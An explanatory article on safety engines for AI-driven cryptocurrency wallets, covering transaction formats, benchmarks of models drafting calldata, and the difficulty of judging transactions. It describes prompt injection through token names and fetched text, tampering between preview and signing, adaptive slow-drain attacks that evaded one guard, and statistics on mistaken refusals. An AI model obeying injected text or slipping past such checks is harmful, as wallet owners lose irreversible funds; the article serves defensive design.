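# Safety engines for cryptocurrency wallets driven by language models

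## Wallets, transactions and where the safety engine sits

A cryptocurrency wallet is an application for controlling an account on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single company runs. In most wallets, the owner fills in a form with a token and an amount, then approves the result. In a newer kind, the owner writes a sentence and a language model turns it into a transaction. The safety engine is the software between that model and the key that signs transactions. It receives each draft transaction and allows it, allows it with conditions, asks the owner to decide, refuses it, or stops all activity. Such wallets are in public use. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that in February 2026 the exchange Coinbase announced wallets that let AI agents spend and trade, with caps per session and per transaction.

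Ava Protocol, a company that builds a wallet assistant of this kind, expected the hardest part to be teaching a model to reason about crypto, but writes that this "turned out to be only one part of the problem". It gives the example "Swap 500 USDC to ETH". USDC is a token that tracks the US dollar, and ether (ETH) is the currency of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. At an illustrative price of $2,500 per ETH, the owner should receive about 0.2 ETH. Ava Protocol says the model understands the request immediately and the remaining work is checking, limiting and confirming. This is the company's account of its own product, and it gives no measurements.

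### Keys, accounts and signatures

An ordinary Ethereum account begins with a private key, a random number that software usually writes as 64 hexadecimal characters. The software computes a public key from the private key, then computes an address from the public key. Other people use the address to pay the account, but they can't work back from it to the private key. When the owner spends, the software produces a signature from the private key and the contents of the transaction. Any computer on the network can then verify that the holder of the key authorised exactly those contents.

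The money stays on the ledger. *Ethereum accounts*, in Ethereum's documentation, explains that an owner holds the private key rather than the money itself. Anyone with a copy of the key can do everything the owner can, and the network cannot tell them apart. For this reason, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works on connecting AI agents to blockchains, describes signing authority as a bearer asset. The signer is the component that holds the private key or a share of it. A safety engine protects the owner only if the signer accepts drafts from the engine alone.

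Ethereum also has accounts without a private key, called smart contracts, which are programs stored on the chain. A smart contract has an address and can hold money, but it acts only when a transaction calls it, and its code alone determines what it does. An owner can keep funds in a smart-contract wallet, a contract whose code checks each spending request against rules before it pays. Such a wallet can also accept a session key, which expires and works only for certain actions.

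### What a transaction contains

The model outputs a draft transaction that is complete but unsigned. The swap needs the fields below, most of which the Ethereum documentation describes in *Transactions*.

| Field | What it holds | In the 500 USDC swap |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The address that receives the payment or the call | The exchange's contract |
| Value | The ETH to send, counted in wei (10^18 wei make 1 ETH) | 0, since the owner pays in USDC |
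| Calldata | The contract function to run, and the values to run it with | Sell 500,000,000 units of USDC and pay the owner at least a stated amount of ETH |
| Nonce | A counter of the account's transactions | The next unused number |
| Gas limit and fee caps | The most computation the transaction may use, and the most it may pay per unit | More than the 21,000 units of a plain payment |
| Chain identifier | The blockchain for which the transaction is valid | 1, Ethereum's main network |

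The calldata contains nearly everything the owner cares about. Someone who read only the recipient and the value would see a payment of zero to an exchange. The first four bytes of the calldata identify the function, and the arguments follow as bare numbers in 32-byte blocks. The amount appears as 500,000,000 because USDC counts in millionths. A token's contract can publish its number of decimal places, and software that assumes the wrong number misstates the amount by a factor of ten or more.

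The nonce and the chain identifier stop anyone from using a signature twice. The network executes only one transaction per nonce from each account. *EIP-155* (Buterin, 2016) proposed adding the chain identifier to the signed data so that a transaction made for Ethereum would not also work on Ethereum Classic, a separate chain with the same transaction format.

Gas is the unit of computation, and the sender pays for the gas used even when the transaction fails. In the documentation's example, a plain payment uses 21,000 units at 200 billionths of an ETH each, so the fee is 0.0042 ETH, or $10.50 at the price assumed here. If a contract call runs out of gas or a condition in the contract's code fails, the call reverts, which means the network undoes the changes the call made.

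### Allowances, pools and slippage

The USDC contract keeps a table of how much USDC each owner has, separate from the wallet's ETH balance. It follows *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), which defines a common interface for tokens. Before an exchange can withdraw tokens, their owner must call the token contract to grant the exchange an allowance, a standing permission to withdraw tokens repeatedly up to a set total. The swap therefore takes two calls, first to the USDC contract to set the allowance and then to the exchange.

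An allowance can remain in force after it has served its purpose. Suppose one draft lets the exchange take exactly 500 USDC and another lets it take an unlimited amount. Both swaps leave the same balances, but after the second, the exchange's contract can still withdraw any USDC the owner holds or later receives, until the owner resets the allowance.

The exchange in this example is a pool, a contract that holds reserves of two tokens and trades with anyone. Uniswap's *Swaps* describes how this differs from an order book, where a buyer trades with a particular seller. In the basic design, the reserves x and y must satisfy x × y = k, and a trade may not lower k. Ignoring fees, adding 500 USDC to a pool with 5,000,000 USDC and 2,000 ETH releases 2,000 × 500 / 5,000,500, or 0.19998 ETH. In a pool a hundredth of that size, the same 500 USDC would buy 0.19802 ETH, about 1% less, because the trade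 itself moves the price, an effect called price impact.

Slippage is the further change in price while the transaction waits for execution. Uniswap's glossary also uses the word for the total difference from the expected price, including price impact. The usual protection is a minimum output written into the calldata, together with a deadline. With a tolerance of 1% on an expected 0.2 ETH, the minimum is 0.198 ETH, and the swap reverts if the pool would pay less.

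### The public queue, and why nobody can undo a transaction

A signed transaction normally goes first into a public queue of pending transactions. Validators, the computers that take turns adding blocks to the chain, choose transactions from this queue and decide their order. Anyone can read the queue, and some people make a business of doing so. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, describes the sandwich trade, in which a trader sees a large purchase waiting, buys the same token just before it, and sells just after it at the higher price the purchase caused. In the running example, a minimum of 0.198 ETH caps the owner's loss from a sandwich trade at 0.002 ETH, about $5. The loss has no cap if the draft omits the minimum. The owner can keep a transaction out of public view by sending it through a private channel to block builders, but then has to trust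 whoever runs the channel.

While the transaction waits, the owner can still try to replace it with another that has the same nonce and a higher fee. Once a validator has put it in a block, it is normally too late to replace. Over the following minutes the network marks the block as justified and then as finalized, after which only an attack costing many billions of dollars could alter it. No bank or administrator can return the money, so a mistaken payment comes back only if the recipient signs a new transaction to send it.

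Algithami compares a blockchain transaction with an ordinary web request, such as a query to a weather service. The query retrieves information, and the caller can repeat it harmlessly. An error does little harm, and the service's operator can restrict or cancel the caller's access key. A blockchain transaction permanently changes a shared record, a key that controls the whole wallet authorizes it, and it takes place among strangers who profit from other people's mistakes. The weather example exaggerates the contrast, since web requests move money too. The main difference from a card payment, which also starts with a web request, is that nobody can order a refund of a blockchain transaction. That difference alone matters for a safety engine, because a check that runs after execution can report a loss but cannot prevent it.

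### One swap, from sentence to chain

Algithami divides the path from request to blockchain into six stages and places the main controls at the fourth, between planning a transaction and signing it. We can trace the swap along a similar path by looking at what each component passes to the next.

A transaction starts when the owner types a short request. A thief with the unlocked phone can enter the same text, and so can malicious software inside the chat interface, so the text alone doesn't show who wrote it.

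The parsing layer, which contains the language model, takes in the sentence along with balances, token lists, earlier messages and perhaps web pages. It outputs a structured request, a record with named fields: sell 500 of the token at this contract address, buy ETH, use the Ethereum network, send the ETH to the owner's address, and accept no less than 0.198 ETH. The sentence supplied only some of these values, and the model or the wallet's defaults supplied the rest.

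Outsiders can attack most easily here, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. Algithami separates direct injection, which comes from the user or a compromised interface, from indirect injection, which comes from material the model fetches during normal work, such as documentation, forum posts or a token's metadata. Anyone can create a token, give it any name and send it to a stranger's address, so even a list of balances can contain text written by an outsider.

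Next, software combines the structured request with a price quote and the account's next nonce to draft two transactions, one for the allowance and one for the exchange. A false price from a compromised data provider could make a bad minimum look reasonable. A corrupted software library could put a different address into the calldata while the structured request stays correct.

The safety engine receives the drafts, the structured request, the owner's policy (the written rules on what the wallet may do) and current data from the chain, and returns a verdict. Ava Protocol says its product checks that a wallet is connected and holds enough USDC, whether it is in manual or automatic mode, and whether the amount is within the spending limit. It then fetches a quote and runs security checks. The company's example limit is $1,000, so 500 USDC passes. Ordinary code makes that comparison, because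 training can make a model respect a limit more often but cannot enforce it. Anyone who can edit the policy or falsify the chain data could tamper at this stage. If the model is allowed to edit the policy, anyone who can inject text into the model may be able to change the policy too.

Once the engine allows a draft transaction, the signer signs it. Algithami describes an attack between these two steps, in which the owner approves a correct preview of a swap and compromised software then adds a second permission before signing. In the survey's remedy, the engine and the signer each compute a digest, a short fingerprint of the transaction, and the signer refuses to sign if its digest differs from the one made at the preview. This does not stop a thief who has stolen the key, because the thief can sign transactions without going through the engine.

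The chain receives the signed transaction and updates the balances. Nobody can alter an amount or an address after signing without invalidating the signature, but other traders' transactions may execute first and move the pool's price. Such a change in the chain's state between the check and the execution is called state drift. It can turn a draft that was sound when the engine checked it into a bad trade.

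The safety engine matters more when no person reviews each draft transaction. In *SoK*, a review of the security of AI agents in commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level the agent only advises, and at the second a person approves exceptions to strict limits. At the top two levels the agent trades without approval for each transaction, so the engine is the last check before the money moves.

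### Three dangers

In the simplest case, the model makes a mistake without any attacker involved. It might sell ETH for USDC when the owner asked to buy ETH with USDC, pick a different token that is also named USDC, or leave out the minimum output. The draft transaction then differs from the owner's intent, meaning the outcome the owner asked for. An engine with a reliable record of that intent can check the draft against it.

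An outsider can also mislead the model through prompt injection or false data. The draft again differs from what the owner wanted, but this time the attacker has designed it to pass the engine's checks. The injected text may also have altered the structured request, so that the request and the draft match but are both wrong. Comparing them therefore catches random errors far better than deliberate ones. If the engine relies on the model's own explanation of a draft, the attacker has a second chance to deceive the engine.

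The remaining danger is that the owner may ask for something that harms other people, such as moving stolen funds or collecting the proceeds of a fraud. The model may work correctly and draft exactly the transaction the owner wants, so every test of whether the transaction matches the owner's wishes will pass. Security research on these wallets has mostly neglected this danger. Algithami's list of adversaries runs from hostile traders to dishonest insiders but does not include an owner who means to injure a third party. The closest entry is a user who writes prompts to get around the wallet's constraints. Mao and colleagues come closer by including market manipulation and regulatory compliance among their five kinds of threat. To handle this danger, an engine needs facts about the recipient and the source of the money, which neither the owner's request nor the calldata will reliably supply.

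### The parts of the engine

The simplest part is the policy, which consists of spending limits, expiry dates, and allowlists that permit only named addresses, contracts or functions. Some of these rules run on the owner's device or a company's server, and others run in the code of a smart-contract wallet. A decoder translates calldata back into functions and amounts. Simulation runs the draft on a copy of the chain's current state and shows what would enter and leave the wallet, including any allowance left over. Because of state drift, the engine can also attach post-conditions, which the chain tests after the calls have run, cancelling the whole transaction if they fail. Some designs add a model reviewer, a second language model that approves or rejects the draft. It may detect a problem that no rule covers, but prompt injection can mislead it too. Separate checks screen for harm to others.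 The last component combines these results into the verdict. It has to fail closed, which means refusing the transaction whenever a check cannot be completed. For example, if the simulation service does not respond, the 500 USDC stays in the wallet.

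## From a sentence to a draft transaction

"Swap 500 USDC to ETH" leaves out the recipient, the blockchain, the exchange and the lowest acceptable price. The parsing layer has to fill these in and turn the request into calldata.

### From words to calldata

The model first sorts the words into fields for the action (swap), the token to sell (USDC), the token to buy (ETH) and the amount (500). It also has to decide whether the amount is what the owner sells or what the owner receives. Here the owner sells 500 USDC, but "Swap some ETH for 500 USDC" fixes the amount received, and exchanges have different functions for the two cases. Since the sentence doesn't include a recipient, the wallet normally fills in the owner's address.

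The wallet then has to turn names into addresses. On Ethereum's main network, USDC means the token contract at one particular address, but any other contract can use the same symbol, so wallets usually look symbols up in a vetted list. People's names also have to be looked up. "Alice" may be in the owner's contacts, while a name such as vitalik.eth is registered with the Ethereum Name Service, a public on-chain registry where the holder of a name can change the address it points to.

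The next step is to choose a contract and function. One widely used Uniswap contract, the version 2 router, has separate functions for selling tokens for ETH, selling ETH for tokens, and trading one token for another. The right function for this example is `swapExactTokensForETH`, which takes the amount to sell, the minimum to receive, the path of tokens to trade through, the recipient and a deadline. Version 2 pools hold only tokens, so the path runs from USDC to wrapped ether (WETH), a token that can be exchanged one to one for ETH. The router converts the WETH to ETH at the end. The token-for-token function would leave the owner with WETH, which has the same value but can't pay for gas.

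The draft transaction gives each amount as a whole number of the token's smallest unit. USDC has six decimal places, so 500 USDC becomes 500,000,000. ETH has 18, so the minimum of 0.198 ETH becomes 198,000,000,000,000,000.

Finally, the call has to be encoded as bytes. The first four bytes identify the function and come from a hash of its name and argument types, so misspelling one type produces a different identifier. The amount of USDC is `1dcd6500` in hexadecimal, with 56 zeros in front to fill its 32-byte block. The path has no fixed length, so its block holds the position where the list begins later in the call. The whole call takes 260 bytes.

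Only the early steps require understanding language. Once the values and the decimals are known, conversion and encoding each have one right answer, which ordinary programming libraries compute reliably.

### Raw calldata or a typed form

A wallet can let the model write all 260 bytes, or it can have the model fill in a typed form, a fixed set of fields that each accept one kind of value, and leave the rest to ordinary code. With the form, the model only has to get the assets, the amount and a few limits right. It can't drop a zero from a 32-byte block or get a function's identifier wrong, because the code writes those parts. The code can still have bugs, but developers can find them by testing, and it handles the same form the same way each time.

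*OmniIntent* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes typed systems such as UniswapX and CoW Swap as more accurate but limited to a few kinds of request, for example trades with a price limit. Systems in which a model writes the transactions accept far more kinds of request but are less accurate, and nobody can formally verify how the model turned the sentence into calls.

Their compromise is a small programming language for requests. Each statement has an action, an optional condition that triggers it and optional limits such as a maximum slippage, and a compiler turns the statements into contract calls. In their evaluation, the language could express 89.6% of a varied set of requests, but this figure doesn't measure how often a model would translate an owner's sentence into the language correctly. The language also accepts vague instructions, such as staking (locking up tokens to earn a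 return) at low risk. A decision module then picks the investment, which moves part of the interpretation into the compiler.

In some systems, the owner signs only the desired outcome, and competing outside programs called solvers choose the calls to reach it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on trust between AI agents and blockchains, argues that this suits language models, which can easily state a goal with a minimum and a deadline but would struggle to find the best sequence of calls across several exchanges. A solver has to satisfy only the conditions in the signed request, so if the model leaves out the minimum, the owner is as exposed as with badly written calldata.

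A typed form covers everything the owner needs for a request as common as the example. For an unusual request, the wallet must either refuse or use calls written by the model, which reintroduces the errors the form was meant to prevent.

### The Transaction Intent Schema

Algithami proposes a standard typed form, the Transaction Intent Schema, which records the desired change and its limits but no calldata. The reference version covers swaps, transfers and delegation of limited powers to another address. For the running example, the schema would contain the following:

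| Field | In the 500 USDC swap | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | SWAP | Whether to trade, pay someone or delegate |
| Token sold: chain identifier and contract address | 1, and the address of the USDC contract | Which chain, and which of the tokens that use the symbol USDC |
| Token bought: chain identifier and contract address | 1, and an address that stands for ETH | The same, for the asset received |
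| Amount sold | 500000000 | Which side the number belongs to, and in what units |
| Minimum received | 198000000000000000 | How bad a price the owner will accept |
| Recipient (optional) | The owner's address | Who gets the ETH |
| Deadline | A time, in seconds since 1970 | How long the request stays valid |
| Request identifier | A unique code | Which request a later approval or log entry refers to |

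The token's chain and address are required, while its symbol and number of decimals are optional. This is the right choice because only the chain and address together identify a token.

The schema still has several gaps. It requires an address for every token, but ETH has no token contract. One program might enter WETH's address and another an agreed placeholder, and software built for one convention could misread a form written under the other. The recipient is optional, so if a form omits it, the software that builds the transaction chooses one. The swap form also cannot request exactly 500 USDC for as little ETH as possible. The survey's more general description would allow this, because it labels each amount as exact, minimum or maximum.

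That description also includes a plain-sentence preview for the owner. In the survey's own example of a deposit into an investment vault, the amount field holds 100,000,000 base units of USDC, which is 100 USDC, but the preview shows 1000. Both fields are well formed, but an owner who approved the preview would be approving a different deposit from the one in the data.

### How often models get it right

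OpenBlock Labs' *Text-To-Transaction* (2025), an early test of how well models produce finished calldata, gave nine models 50 requests to send ETH or tokens, wrap tokens, or move them between chains. None of the requests were swaps. The models could search the web, look up contract interfaces, query the chain and run Python. The best model, Claude 4, got 35.3% of the transactions fully right. Of its answers, 94.1% were valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and 60.8% had the correct destination address, but only 35.3% had the correct calldata. The sample is small, and the percentages fit 51 requests better than the stated 50 (18 of 51 is 35.3%).

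In *EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each model writes a short program that calls a library to encode the transactions. The test software then runs them on a copy of BNB Smart Chain, which executes the same kind of contracts as Ethereum. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first among 20 models, averaging 8,236 out of 10,700 points over five rounds of 107 tasks. It passed an average of 35.0 of the 62 single-action tasks and 41.0 of the 45 tasks that take several steps.

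The longer tasks went better, but under different conditions. On those tasks the model could query balances, see the result of each transaction and try again with a points penalty, whereas a single-action task allowed one attempt. On the real chain, retrying costs money and isn't always possible. The instructions were also clearer than many owners' would be. Three other models rated 90.1% of the wordings as precise and none as vague. The test for swaps was lenient too, with a tolerance of 5%. In the running example, it would accept 0.19 ETH in place of 0.2, a difference of $25.

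The largest of these benchmarks, *INTENT2TX* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), is built from real transactions. The researchers filtered about a million Ethereum calls from March 2025 to January 2026 down to 29,921 single-step cases, and joined successive actions by the same account into 1,575 multi-step cases. From each transaction, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the sentence an owner might have typed to request it. The researchers gave samples of these sentences to 16 models, along with a list of common addresses. Each model had to return the contract, the function and its values, and ordinary code encoded them.

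They scored the answers in two ways. For an exact match, the contract address, the function and every value had to equal those in the real transaction. For the execution test, which covered single-step cases, they ran the real transaction and the model's version on a copy of the chain from one block earlier. They then checked whether both changed account balances by the same amounts, to within 1%. The ranges below run from the weakest model to the strongest.

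| Measure | Without examples | With three retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, single-step | 0–6% | 19–42% |
| Exact match, multi-step | 0–11% | 10–32% |
| Runs without failing, single-step | 20–68% | 51–74% |
| Same balance changes, single-step | 19–62% | 49–71% |

The retrieved examples were similar past requests with their correct transactions. The software ranked them mainly by shared contract and function. If it took the new request's contract and function from the correct answer, which a working wallet would not have, the results in the right-hand column are too optimistic.

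The researchers also trained a smaller model on common operations, such as transfers and swaps, and tested it on rarer ones. It improved on some of these but stayed weak or got worse on governance votes and on supplying tokens to pools. Training on common requests is therefore not a dependable way to cover the unusual ones that typed forms leave out.

### Why the two scores differ

Without examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real transaction exactly in 1% of cases but produced the same balance changes in 62%. Much of this gap arises because the test by Pan and colleagues requires details of the real transaction that no reader could recover from the sentence. One sentence asks to send 15,107,747.49 SPELL, but the real transfer used all 18 of the token's decimal places. Claude Opus 4.5 sent 15,107,747 SPELL, which fails the exact test though it differs from the real amount by about three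 millionths of one percent. Deadlines cause the same problem, since owners rarely state one. A model may also reach the right result through a different contract.

Exact matching therefore understates what the models can do, but comparing balance changes overstates it, because two drafts can move the same money and expose the owner to different risks. A swap with no minimum output produces the same balances as a protected one when both are tested on a copy of the chain where nobody is trading against them. Granting an unlimited allowance doesn't change balances either. So the best model's 71% score on balance changes may include drafts that would be unsafe to sign.

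The strongest models tested in all three benchmarks date from 2025. Nobody appears to have published scores on these benchmarks for the more capable models released in 2026, which may well do better.

### Errors inside a valid format

Some mistakes are easy to catch. When Pan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to sell a token for ETH, it put a decimal amount in a field for whole numbers, which any encoder would reject. But in the same answer it chose the function for buying tokens with ETH, which has a valid name but makes the opposite trade. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a swap from late November 2025 a deadline in March of that year. The deadline was a well-formed number, but the exchange would have refused the trade as expired.

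A false token can do more damage. Suppose the owner asks to buy USDC and the parsing layer picks an imitation with the same symbol. The address has the right length, and the contract has the usual functions. The token's creator can issue as many units as the trade requires, so the swap meets its minimum output even though the owner has bought worthless tokens.

Addresses have the same format on every chain that follows Ethereum's design, so an address doesn't show which chain it belongs to. On the wrong chain, the address may hold a different contract or none. If there is no contract, the network ignores the calldata, transfers any ETH included, and records the transaction as successful. A token's number of decimal places can also differ between chains. The common version of USDC on BNB Smart Chain has 18, so 500,000,000 units there are worth half a billionth of a dollar.

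Wrong decimals can also remove a transaction's protection without making it fail. If the software gives ETH six decimal places, the minimum of 0.198 ETH becomes 198,000 wei, less than a trillionth of an ETH, and the swap will go through at almost any price. If it gives USDC 18 places, the 500 becomes 500 trillion USDC. The swap then fails because nobody owns that much, but the call that sets the allowance succeeds, because an allowance can exceed the owner's balance, and the allowance is in effect unlimited.

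Ordinary code can prevent many of these errors by taking the address from a vetted list for the chosen chain, the number of decimals from the token's contract and the time from a clock. The code still depends on the amount the model read from the sentence, and a wrong amount can look as plausible as a right one. One sentence in the benchmark gives a minimum of 153.71 million tokens, while the real transaction, at the usual 18 decimals, required at least 1,537 million. The model that wrote the sentence had apparently misplaced a decimal point, and the researchers missed the mistake in their spot checks.

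## Why judging a transaction is harder than drafting it

The parsing layer has done its job when the draft transaction matches the owner's request. The safety engine has to stop drafts that would harm the owner or someone else and let the others through. Letting safe drafts through matters because it would be easy to build an engine that never lost money by refusing everything.

The claim tested here is that reducing errors to a rate the wallet's owner could accept, and showing that this has been achieved, are both harder for the safety engine than for the part that drafts transactions. Which part takes more code is a separate question.

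The claim that judging a transaction is harder than drafting it depends on whether anyone can write complete rules for what counts as a harmful transaction. Checking an answer usually takes less work than finding one. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute, because a sudoku has complete rules. Part of the engine's work is similar. Software can decode the 260 bytes of the example swap and compare every value with the structured request almost instantly.

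### What builders say

The pseudonymous developer Wallet Guy puts it most bluntly in *611 Tests Later*, a post promoting a wallet service for AI agents, writing that the hardest part "isn't the crypto; it's the guardrails". Even this doesn't quite compare judging a transaction with drafting one, because "the crypto" seems to mean transaction formats and signing on many chains rather than understanding language.

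LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent* introduces a software library that lets AI agents make payments. The company warns that "guardrails are just more code, and code has bugs", so it puts all its limits in one small component, which it says is the only code that must be correct. It keeps this component small partly by limiting what the library can do. A table lists token swaps as supported, but the text advises developers who need swaps to add another framework.

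Ava Protocol describes what makes safety hard, though it doesn't say safety is harder than parsing. Its example is a wallet with four unlimited allowances, unfamiliar program code attached to the account, and USDC that leaves as soon as it arrives. The company says collecting these facts is easier than recognising that the unfamiliar code changes what the other facts mean. A thief may already control the account, so cancelling the allowances is no longer the first priority, and any money the owner adds may be stolen too.

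All three promote products they advertise as safe, which gives them a reason to describe safety as difficult. None reports error rates or engineering time for the two layers.

### A known answer and an opponent who adapts

Developers can grade a parser against known answers, and Pan and colleagues had nearly 30,000 real transactions for this. A score on a representative sample of requests predicts how well the parser will handle similar ones, because wallet owners don't look for sentences it will misread.

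Thieves look for draft transactions that the engine will wrongly allow. A parser that misreads 1% of requests still reads the other 99% correctly. But if an engine misses 1% of known attacks, a thief who finds one of them can use it repeatedly against every wallet that runs the same engine.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a related problem, in which models guarded secrets against an attacking program that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, while a filter in ordinary code leaked nothing. The result favours ordinary code, but a program can search an answer for a known secret, whereas nobody has a list of every harmful transaction for it to check against.

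Developers can't expect to eliminate prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack that hides commands in text sent to a database. Programmers can stop SQL injection by marking the text as data, so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models don't distinguish data from commands, so the agency thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. The engine therefore has to treat any draft transaction as possibly an attacker's work.

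*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested a guard for AI-controlled wallets on 140 harmful scenarios, including some designed with knowledge of the guard. The guard failed to prevent nine, all from one family built to stay within its rules. Another family also adapted to the guard, but none of its scenarios succeeded. Knowing the defence therefore helps an attacker but doesn't guarantee success.

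### What each layer has to know

To draft the swap, the parsing layer needs the owner's sentence, the account's address and balances, a token list and a price quote. All of these are available when the owner presses enter.

Judging the swap takes more information than drafting it. The owner may need the 500 USDC for rent on Friday, or may never want to trade in a pool that opened yesterday. Few people write such limits down. The engine also has to know how the exchange's contract behaves. An administrator can replace the code of some contracts, so reading the code today doesn't establish what the contract will do in the next block. Even a complete description of the chain can become outdated through state drift.

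Software has trouble inferring people's intentions from their blockchain transactions. *Know Your Intent* (2025) tested this on transactions in decentralised finance, meaning trading and lending through smart contracts. A single language model had an F1 score of 0.30, while the best conventional classifier in the comparison scored 0.62. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The paper claims that its own system of several cooperating agents does better, but acknowledges that it needs improvement on intentions that take several steps or depend on outside circumstances. A safety engine has an easier task because it also sees the user's request, but it still has to infer whatever the request leaves out.

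### Errors that look like success

Parsing errors are often easy to detect because they make the transaction fail. In single-step cases tested by Pan and colleagues, GPT 5.2 with retrieved examples produced transactions that ran 74.4% of the time, and that also made the right balance changes 69.7% of the time. The transaction therefore failed in 25.6% of cases, and ran but changed the balances wrongly in 4.7%. A wallet that simulates each draft would detect the failures, about five in six of the errors, before spending anything on gas.

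The true share of hidden errors is probably higher, because comparing balances doesn't reveal an unlimited allowance. A draft that grants one would also look fine to the owner, who receives 0.2 ETH and a message that the swap succeeded. The owner would lose money weeks later, if someone found a way to use the allowance.

Developers can improve a parser quickly because they see failed transactions every day and can correct them. With a safety engine, they hear at once from owners whose good transactions were refused, but they learn about a wrongly allowed draft only after a theft, if anyone traces the theft back to it. Developers who rely on this feedback alone will tend to make the engine allow too much.

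### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

*When LLMs Sign Transactions*, published by Zealynx, a firm that sells security audits, argues that allowances can be more dangerous than payments because the loss can happen long after anyone reviewed the draft. In the simplest case, where a draft would leave an untrusted address with an unlimited allowance, Ghosh's guard refused all ten drafts because one of its rules forbids any such allowance to remain after the calls have run.

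A slow drain is harder to detect. Suppose a dishonest pool always pays just above the minimum, so that each swap of 500 USDC returns 0.198 ETH and the owner loses $5. Honest trades sometimes cost that much, so no single swap justifies a refusal, but after 100 swaps the owner has lost $500.

The nine failures in Ghosh's test worked this way. Each scenario consisted of 20 to 30 planned swaps that lost about 1.8% apiece, below the guard's limit of 3% per transaction. A $5,000 per-session budget stopped the losses at between $4,530 and $4,760. Without the guard, the attacker would have taken between $5,700 and $10,800. LambdaClass uses a similar remedy, adding up everything the wallet has spent in the past hour and day. Both remedies are simple to program and limit the damage without identifying the attacker. An attacker who can wait for the next session or the next day gets a new budget.

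### Why most refusals could be mistakes

Harmful drafts are presumably rare, so even an accurate engine will be wrong most of the times it refuses. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 drafts are harmful; nobody appears to have measured the real figure. Suppose also that the engine stops 94% of harmful drafts and passes 97.5% of harmless ones, the rates Ghosh measured for one guard on one set of scenarios. It would then stop 94 harmful drafts and about 2,500 harmless ones.

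The engine then stops 94 harmful drafts and misses 6. It also refuses 2.5% of the 99,900 harmless drafts, which is about 2,498. Of its 2,592 refusals, 96% are false alarms. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result as the chance that a refused draft is harmful:

(0.001 × 0.94) / (0.001 × 0.94 + 0.999 × 0.025) ≈ 0.036

So about one refusal in 28 is correct. In Ghosh's test, where more than half the scenarios were harmful, nearly all of the guard's refusals were correct.

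The table shows what would improve matters.

| Harmful drafts stopped | Harmless drafts refused | False alarms among all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 94 of 100 | 2.5% (about 2,498) | 96% |
| 100 of 100 | 2.5% (about 2,498) | 96% |
| 94 of 100 | 0.1% (about 100) | 52% |
| 94 of 100 | 0.01% (about 10) | 10% |

Catching every attack barely changes the last column, so improving those figures requires a much lower rate of false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed this for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. It assumed that 20 of every 1,000,000 log records came from an intrusion. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that never missed an intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*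 (2022) found that false-alarm rates were only nominally better and that most detectors still flagged roughly one harmless event in a hundred.

An engine with a high share of false alarms can still be worth using. If each harmful draft would have cost $500, stopping 94 of them saves $47,000. That is about $19 for each of 2,498 false alarms, so the engine pays for itself if a mistaken refusal costs the owner less than that in time and missed trades. This assumes that owners don't override correct refusals along with mistaken ones. But Axelsson, citing research on power stations and paper mills, expected most operators to have stopped trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

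The problem also applies only to refusals based on a guess about harm. When an owner sets a limit of $1,000 and the engine refuses a swap of $1,200, it is following an instruction, so the rarity of theft doesn't affect whether the refusal is right.

### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a developer wants to show that an engine fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 1 in 10,000, which requires 29,956 trials. If the engine fails once, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

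*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a shortcut for this calculation. If a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, its risk is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ghosh's guard prevented any loss in all 50 scenarios that involved state drift, but by this rule it could still fail in up to 6% of such cases. Wallet Guy's title gives 611 tests and its text gives more than 626. These aren't all separate simulated attacks, but even if they were, passing them all would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 200.

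The same arithmetic applies to parsers, but they have two advantages. First, a parser can be useful at a much higher error rate, provided that something else catches its mistakes. Second, developers can test a parser on real transactions from the blockchain's history, whereas nobody has 30,000 different attacks on wallets run by language models with which to test a safety engine. A developer could generate that many by varying the amounts and addresses in a dozen known attacks, but the resulting tests would be far from independent.

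The calculation doesn't hold against an opponent who adapts. A thief can study an engine and choose the attack it is most likely to miss. The engine might pass 30,000 trials and then fail every time against an attack invented the following week, because the trials came from a different population of transactions.

A mathematical proof can show that some rules hold for every possible input, including those an attacker has yet to think of. LambdaClass says it is exploring Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, to prove that a wallet can never spend more than its daily limit. Such a proof would not show whether a payment within the limit is a theft.

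### The case for the other side

Parsing is far from solved. In the test by Pan and colleagues, the best models matched only 42% of single-step transactions exactly, even with retrieved examples. Zealynx places the greatest risk in the parsing layer, where a model turns an ambiguous request into exact calldata, but the defences it recommends are mostly limits outside the model.

A spending cap, by contrast, is much simpler than any parser. Ava Protocol's example takes two lines to reject a transaction if the amount exceeds the limit, and no prompt can change the result of that comparison. It is harder to supply the right amount. The example swap trades 500 USDC whether the draft grants an allowance of 500 or an unlimited one, so a cap that checks only the trade will pass both.

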